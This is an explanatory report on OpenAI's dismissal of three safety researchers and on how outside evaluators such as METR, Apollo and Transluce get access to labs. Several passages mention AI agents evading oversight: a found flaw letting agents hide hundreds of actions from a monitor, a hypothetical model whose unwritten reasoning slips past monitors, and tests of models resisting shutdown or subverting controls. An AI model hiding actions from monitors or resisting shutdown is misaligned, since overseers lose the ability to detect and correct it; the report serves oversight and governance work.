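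OpenAI later accused Apple, in a court filing on 27 November, of continuing to access former employees' personal devices and accounts to "monitor and ensnare departing employees", as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. The alleged monitoring differs from OpenAI's own phone searches, in which it asked current employees to unlock their phones in person during an investigation. Still, OpenAI's lawyers may find the filing awkward if any of the three researchers sues over the searches.

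### The comparison with 2024

The 2024 column below covers only Aschenbrenner, because too little is known about Pavel Izmailov's dismissal to compare it. Much of the table is based on the employees' own accounts.

| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Korbak | Balesni | Wang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content shared | A document on safety planning, with a line about when AGI might arrive | Not disclosed | A proposal against opaque designs, with secrets removed | None identified |
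| Recipient | Three outside researchers | METR, and Greenblatt while he worked for it | Greenblatt | None identified |
| Authorisation | No specific permission, but he says sharing such documents was normal | OpenAI assigned him to work with METR, but had not approved Signal | He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt | OpenAI gave her access to the inbox for recruiting |
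| Written reasons | None published; he says OpenAI identified the line it objected to | None, he says | None, he says | None, she says |
| Prior safety complaints | A memo to the board about security, which led to a formal warning | Concerns about monitorability and METR's access | An internal proposal, which he discussed with a director | The July letter on the pace of AI development |

The researchers dismissed in 2026 have a stronger claim to authorisation than Aschenbrenner did. He relied on custom, while Korbak and Balesni each say that OpenAI had approved the contact itself, which leaves only its form and content in dispute. None of the three researchers dismissed in 2026 has reported an earlier warning like the one Aschenbrenner received over his memo.

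The information suspected of being leaked in 2026 was more sensitive than the dates in Aschenbrenner's document, which were of little use to a rival. The design of OpenAI's latest model had just appeared in the press, and it could save a rival months of research. If one of the three did reveal it, most companies would have dismissed that person.

OpenAI also seems to have said less this time. Aschenbrenner says the company told him its reasons, down to a line in the document, so he could dispute them in detail. Thezvi thought this had made OpenAI look worse and might have influenced how it handled the later case. A general reason is harder to contradict, but outsiders also have little basis for believing it.

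### An innocent explanation and a retaliatory one

One possibility is that OpenAI acted in good faith. Someone had leaked details of its most closely guarded technology, and it had to investigate. Some of the staff who knew about the design were in regular contact with an outsider who was campaigning on that subject. They had used an unapproved app and set their messages to disappear, so the company could no longer check what they had told him. At the time, Glaese was insisting that outsiders must not see OpenAI's intellectual property. The company might have decided that it could not trust these staff with both its secrets and its outside contacts, even if it could not prove that they had leaked anything. The investigation might also have found an unrelated breach by Wang.

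OpenAI's earlier tolerance supports this explanation. It had let Korbak criticise it in public, and no one has reported that it dismissed the other employees who signed the July letter. It also kept working with METR and Redwood after the dismissals. Altman had publicly promised more outside scrutiny two or three weeks before the dismissals, so firing three well-known safety researchers was certain to look bad, and a company that cared only about its reputation would have wanted a strong reason to do it. The discovery of the recording device on 30 September may have increased anxiety about leaks, but it came too late to explain the phone searches.

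One possible explanation is that OpenAI wanted to be rid of the three because of their advocacy. They were central to the main safety campaigns that were causing it trouble. Balesni wanted it to give up a promising design, Korbak wanted METR to see more, and Wang wanted the whole industry to slow down. On this view, a leak inquiry gave the company an opportunity to search their phones, where it could expect to find some breach of a broad policy. It then dismissed all three at the same hour for different reasons. These concerned contact that was part of Korbak's job, conversations that Balesni says the company had approved, and access that Wang had asked the company to remove.

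However, they were also all covered by the same investigation, and investigators may have found different problems on different phones. Investigators who believed several people were working together would have good reason to meet them all at the same time.

Balesni has suggested a third possibility, writing that part of him wished the cause was only "a badly executed investigation" by people who were paranoid and short of sleep after a difficult summer. An honest mistake would be unfair to the researchers, but it would not be retaliation and would probably be lawful in California. OpenAI may also have had mixed motives, which would not by themselves defeat a retaliation claim under the contributing-factor test. SB 53 does not name METR or Greenblatt as recipients of protected disclosures, so a court would look mainly at what the three researchers had told managers and directors.

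The following evidence would help to separate the innocent explanation from the retaliatory one.

| Evidence | What would support OpenAI | What would support the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| How investigators chose whom to question | They questioned everyone who knew about the design and had outside contacts | They began with known critics |
| Treatment of other staff who used Signal with outsiders or kept access to old inboxes | OpenAI dismissed them too | OpenAI took no action |
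| The rules for the METR inquiry, and Balesni's authorisation | They required approved channels or excluded written material | They allowed what the researchers did, or did not address it |
| Greenblatt's copy of the proposal | It describes an unpublished OpenAI design | It contains nothing that OpenAI had kept secret |
| Mail logs and Wang's requests to IT | She searched, forwarded or repeatedly opened the executive's messages | The logs show automatic fetching, one opened message and ignored requests |
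| Managers' messages before the phone searches | They discuss only the leak | They complain about the three's advocacy |

OpenAI's treatment of other staff would probably be the most useful evidence, because it doesn't require guessing at motives. Identifying The Information's source would be less useful. OpenAI has never publicly accused the three of talking to the press, so even if the source was someone else, the company could still say they had broken its rules.

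### Fear among colleagues

The evidence that the dismissals have frightened other employees consists of testimony. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were "afraid to talk to third parties now" and afraid to raise safety concerns. According to The Hans India, Wang wrote that she worried employees would be too afraid to tell auditors "what's really going on". The open letter says much the same, and adds that employees no longer know which activities OpenAI permits.

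These reports of fear among staff are second-hand and come from people in dispute with the company. But employees who are afraid to speak are unlikely to say so to a reporter under their own names. OpenAI's research leaders replied that safety debates happen every day at the company and are often "highly critical". Both accounts could be accurate, because the leaders were describing internal debate, while much of the reported fear is about contact with outsiders.

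Pamela Mishkin, a former employee, wrote that the dismissals would have a "chilling effect on any employee dissent" and would undermine the labs' commitments to outside evaluation, which depend on safety researchers who trust both executives and evaluators. Girish Sastry, also a former employee, wrote that OpenAI "throws around vague explanations" and expects people to forget. Neither claimed to know what the three had done. Thezvi, who collected these comments, found none from current OpenAI staff, who may have been afraid, followed legal advice, or known facts that outsiders did not.

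Nobody has published a measurement of the effect. OpenAI could compare how often its safety staff contacted outside researchers, or raised concerns through its Integrity Line, before and after September. An independent body could survey the staff anonymously, but without an earlier survey it could not show how much had changed.

### The response in Congress

On the day the news broke, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and promised to send OpenAI a demand for transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November.

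*Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes the lawmakers' letter. They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. They wanted Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and they wanted OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until there was independent oversight.

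The letter calls the three "apparent whistleblowers" and says that OpenAI fired them for sharing information with an outside group. This goes further than the researchers' own account, which is that whatever they shared was authorised and contained no secrets. If they are right, they leaked nothing. Their warnings to managers and directors could still count as whistleblowing, but OpenAI does not give those warnings as its reason for firing them.

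The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that, months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees had told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. This suggests that staff had reported a serious weakness internally and that executives had put the schedule first, but it does not show why OpenAI dismissed anyone in September. On the day of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said that in a replay of the Hugging Face incident, its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

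It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the October letter. Casar had sent an earlier letter about the company's security incidents on 10 August, and OpenAI replied to that one. Two days after the reply, Casar (2026) told Altman that it was "insufficient" and that the company had not released the logs he had asked for. He requested a further answer by 15 September, according to a press release from his office. The 20 Democrats were in the minority in the House, so they could not compel OpenAI to produce anything.

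If OpenAI believes that privacy prevents it from telling Congress what the three researchers did, it could ask them for permission to disclose their files.

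## Outside evaluators and the rules on what staff may tell them

An employee who wants a second opinion on a dangerous model may not have to leak anything if her employer has already brought in outside experts. Until recently, evaluators had little contact with a lab's staff. They assessed what models could do and looked for loopholes the company had missed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR, the best known of them, once described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots without firm commitments on access (*Clarifying METR's auditing role*).

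In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to accept embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who assess a developer's safety from within, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in an essay, and Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also accept such evaluators and give them "employee-like access". Later that month, the two companies joined Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI in signing a voluntary White House accord that includes independent assessments.

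### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given six METR employees access to company laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with those of its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's post at length. Anthropic's staff may share information with the six as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Neither Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy nor SB 53 gives employees this kind of permission to share confidential safety information with a private organisation.

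Anthropic excluded architectures because they have a high risk of leaking, Hindustan Times reported, but it is unclear how far the exclusion goes. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes model architecture as off limits altogether. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists only "certain model architecture details" among the subjects Anthropic can redact from what METR publishes. Both could be right, since people with wide access to internal systems will probably learn some facts about the architecture even if nobody explains it to them.

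METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, though it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. METR can publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal the removed information. These terms seem to have improved during the talks. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, and a source later said Anthropic had become more open.

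Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic has created three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier while it reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge publicly. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

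METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk reports before its staff had desks at the company. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It published two more reviews after the October announcement, on 20 October and 5 November. NPR reported that METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research alarmed people in the field, and that some called for new regulation.

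### OpenAI's summer pilot

OpenAI had tried a more restricted arrangement from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. The two could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers' company-issued devices "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

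The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on all this. The public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR said it had done so. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not tell what was missing or how much it mattered. The two organisations had accepted these terms, and UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities* notes that they did not intend the pilot to make the monitoring system fully transparent to the public. They said they expected more openness in future.

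METR had been able to say more in a similar exercise that spring with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can use such a statement to judge how far to trust a report, and it reveals no secrets.

### OpenAI's November contracts

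On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It may also reassess OpenAI's monitoring, though METR and OpenAI had not yet agreed on the scope. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

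The assessors will see some of the material OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, training data and unfinished models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But their contracts give them far less access than METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

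| Arrangement | Staff the evaluator can speak to | What the company can withhold | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Employees generally | Customer data, privileged material, architecture | Assessments without approval; METR can criticise redactions |
| OpenAI, METR and Redwood, summer pilot | Some technical staff | Anything outside the material it agreed to show | A broad summary; they could not disclose redactions |
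| OpenAI and Apollo | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Information it cannot supply for technical reasons, or withholds for security or intellectual property | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect them |
| OpenAI and Transluce | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Any further access that Transluce requests | A report on released models only; Transluce can say if redactions affected its conclusions |

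The table leaves out Goodfire and METR's November contract, whose terms are less clear. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi noted OpenAI's footnote acknowledging that METR's assessment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed. He welcomed the agreements but concluded that they did not fulfil Altman's pledge. None of the four assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which was Jacob Hilton's original worry about the Preparedness Framework.

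OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". That is plausible for pilots this short, and Transluce plans to return in early 2027 with broader access. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, wrote that during his last week at OpenAI he saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

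### A model whose reasoning nobody can read

Suppose an engineer notices that her company's next model solves hard problems while writing out almost none of its reasoning. She believes a new architecture lets it pass numbers, rather than words, from one step to the next. If so, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning may miss misbehaviour it would have caught before.

At Anthropic, she could describe these effects to METR's staff as she would to a colleague, show them transcripts, and say that the monitor was missing things. She could not explain the architecture. It is unclear whether she could even say that the architecture was the cause, since this would reveal something about the design without describing how it works. She could ask a company lawyer, but then the company would know she was planning to raise the matter.

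METR could check much of her story without understanding the design. It could plant the same 100 examples of misbehaviour in the old model's work and in the new model's. If the monitor caught 90 in the old model's work and 55 in the new model's, METR could publish that result without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic might make METR delete a sentence that blamed the architecture, but METR could then tell readers that it disagreed with the deletion, and an expert might guess what the sentence said.

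At OpenAI, Apollo would be the natural organisation to tell, because it is assessing whether people could detect a model's reasoning about subversion. The engineer could speak to Apollo if OpenAI had put her on its list of approved staff and Apollo had permission to examine the model concerned. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo can suggest names for the list, but OpenAI decides. If she approached Apollo without being on the list, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance with her. OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees, but that request would also identify her.

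Apollo also could not publish what the engineer told it unless OpenAI formally confirmed the information or Apollo established it independently. This rule would keep a mistaken rumour out of the report, but it would also let OpenAI keep out a true but inconvenient statement, at least until Apollo found its own evidence. Apollo might well find some, because it is allowed to query unfinished versions of some models. If OpenAI refused to confirm the engineer's statement, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that Apollo must send any follow-up on confidential information through OpenAI.

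Transluce might discover the problem without her help, because it can read the raw reasoning of at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. It cannot publish results about such models, but it would give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also raise concerns with the committee directly. OpenAI's directors could therefore learn of the danger before launch without the public knowing. METR could pursue the question if the model came from the training run it was examining.

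At either company, she can also tell California's Attorney General about the design, including the architecture, if SB 53 covers her and she reasonably believes the design creates a catastrophic risk.

### Who selects, pays and removes the evaluators

Experts told Reuters they were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but they could also be used to keep out a persistent critic. OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who now works for METR, of a leak, which he denies. It is not known whether OpenAI would admit him again.

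Payment is less of a problem for the nonprofits. METR says on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and credits for using their models. In August, METR reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce is also taking no money from OpenAI, except to cover computing, equipment and a temporary workspace.

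The independence of the commercial evaluators is harder to judge. Anthropic thinks evaluators should be independent. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* explains that this means, for example, holding no shares in the developer and receiving no funding from it. Faculty would not meet the funding condition if it charged Anthropic a fee. Thezvi thought Goodfire's work looked much like contracting for OpenAI. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

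Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company depends on it for continued access. Transluce's published terms include no protection against early termination, and OpenAI could decline to renew a pilot if it disliked the results. Anthropic compares its arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But those examiners work for public authorities, and a bank cannot choose or dismiss them.

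Bank examiners also work in larger teams. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell argued that six people could not audit a frontier lab and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack supports his argument. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), its investigators had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

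### Anonymity and retaliation

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. It is unclear from news reports of Anthropic's published terms whether the company agreed. An employee who visits METR's desks in a shared office is not anonymous, though she could contact the team in other ways. Apollo's rules make anonymity harder still, because Apollo cannot ask OpenAI to confirm a fact without revealing that somebody disclosed it, which could identify the source if few people knew.

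Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. That access would let assessors learn of concerns that nobody had brought to them, but it would expose private conversations between employees who had not agreed to take part.

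Anthropic allows employees to tell METR about risks within permitted subjects, so an employee who does this has not leaked. But this permission does not protect her from a manager who resents what she said. She would be safer if she also told a manager or the Attorney General, because SB 53 covers reports to them but not to evaluators.

Staff also need to know exactly what the company has authorised. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face inquiry, says the company told him it was firing him for dealing with a third party through unapproved channels, Hindustan Times reported. OpenAI says he broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors. Such rules could name the approved apps, set how long staff must keep messages, specify whether an evaluator's contractors count as part of its team,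 and protect employees who make honest mistakes. One advantage of OpenAI's list of approved staff is that people on it have evidence that they may talk to Apollo.

### The case for exclusions and the critics' answer

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it offers evaluators deep access, and in return they publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Those reasons explain why the company withholds information from the public, but not why it withholds any from METR. Companies withhold information from evaluators because an evaluator's staff could take what they learn to a rival.

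Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how staff use code names for unreleased models, even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean, and keep separate copies of their code that only the people on an evaluation can open. But code names do not stop a researcher from taking confidential knowledge to a new job. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

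The critics mainly answer that a trade secret can also be evidence of a danger. Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment needs an employee's level of access, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety organisation, says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that evaluators can test, for example, whether a model resists being shut down, but only the training records can show whether the developer trained it to do well on that test. OpenAI has promised Apollo not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, but Apollo would find it hard to detect a breach because OpenAI could give intellectual property as the reason.

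The companies have a good argument for withholding architectures from evaluators as long as evaluators can measure a design's effects without seeing it. The argument is weaker when the design makes those measurements unreliable. If a model does much of its reasoning without writing it down, a test that relies on its written reasoning may miss problems, and an evaluator who does not know about the design has no reason to distrust the result. A lab could at least warn evaluators of this, or show the design to one or two of them, if they agree to stricter terms.

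### How close this comes to the letter's request

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* called for a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach an independent organisation with relevant expertise. METR has that expertise. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to meeting the rest of the request, because current employees can share most risk-related information with METR, and METR can publish its conclusions. OpenAI's contracts fall much further short, because the company decides which employees its assessors can speak to.

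Even Anthropic's agreement makes METR an auditor rather than a place to report concerns. As far as is known, METR has no duty to respond to an employee who raises a concern or to investigate it, and the permission to share information does not cover former staff. Anthropic could fill much of this gap by letting METR run a reporting line open to current and former staff, and by promising in writing not to try to identify the people who use it.
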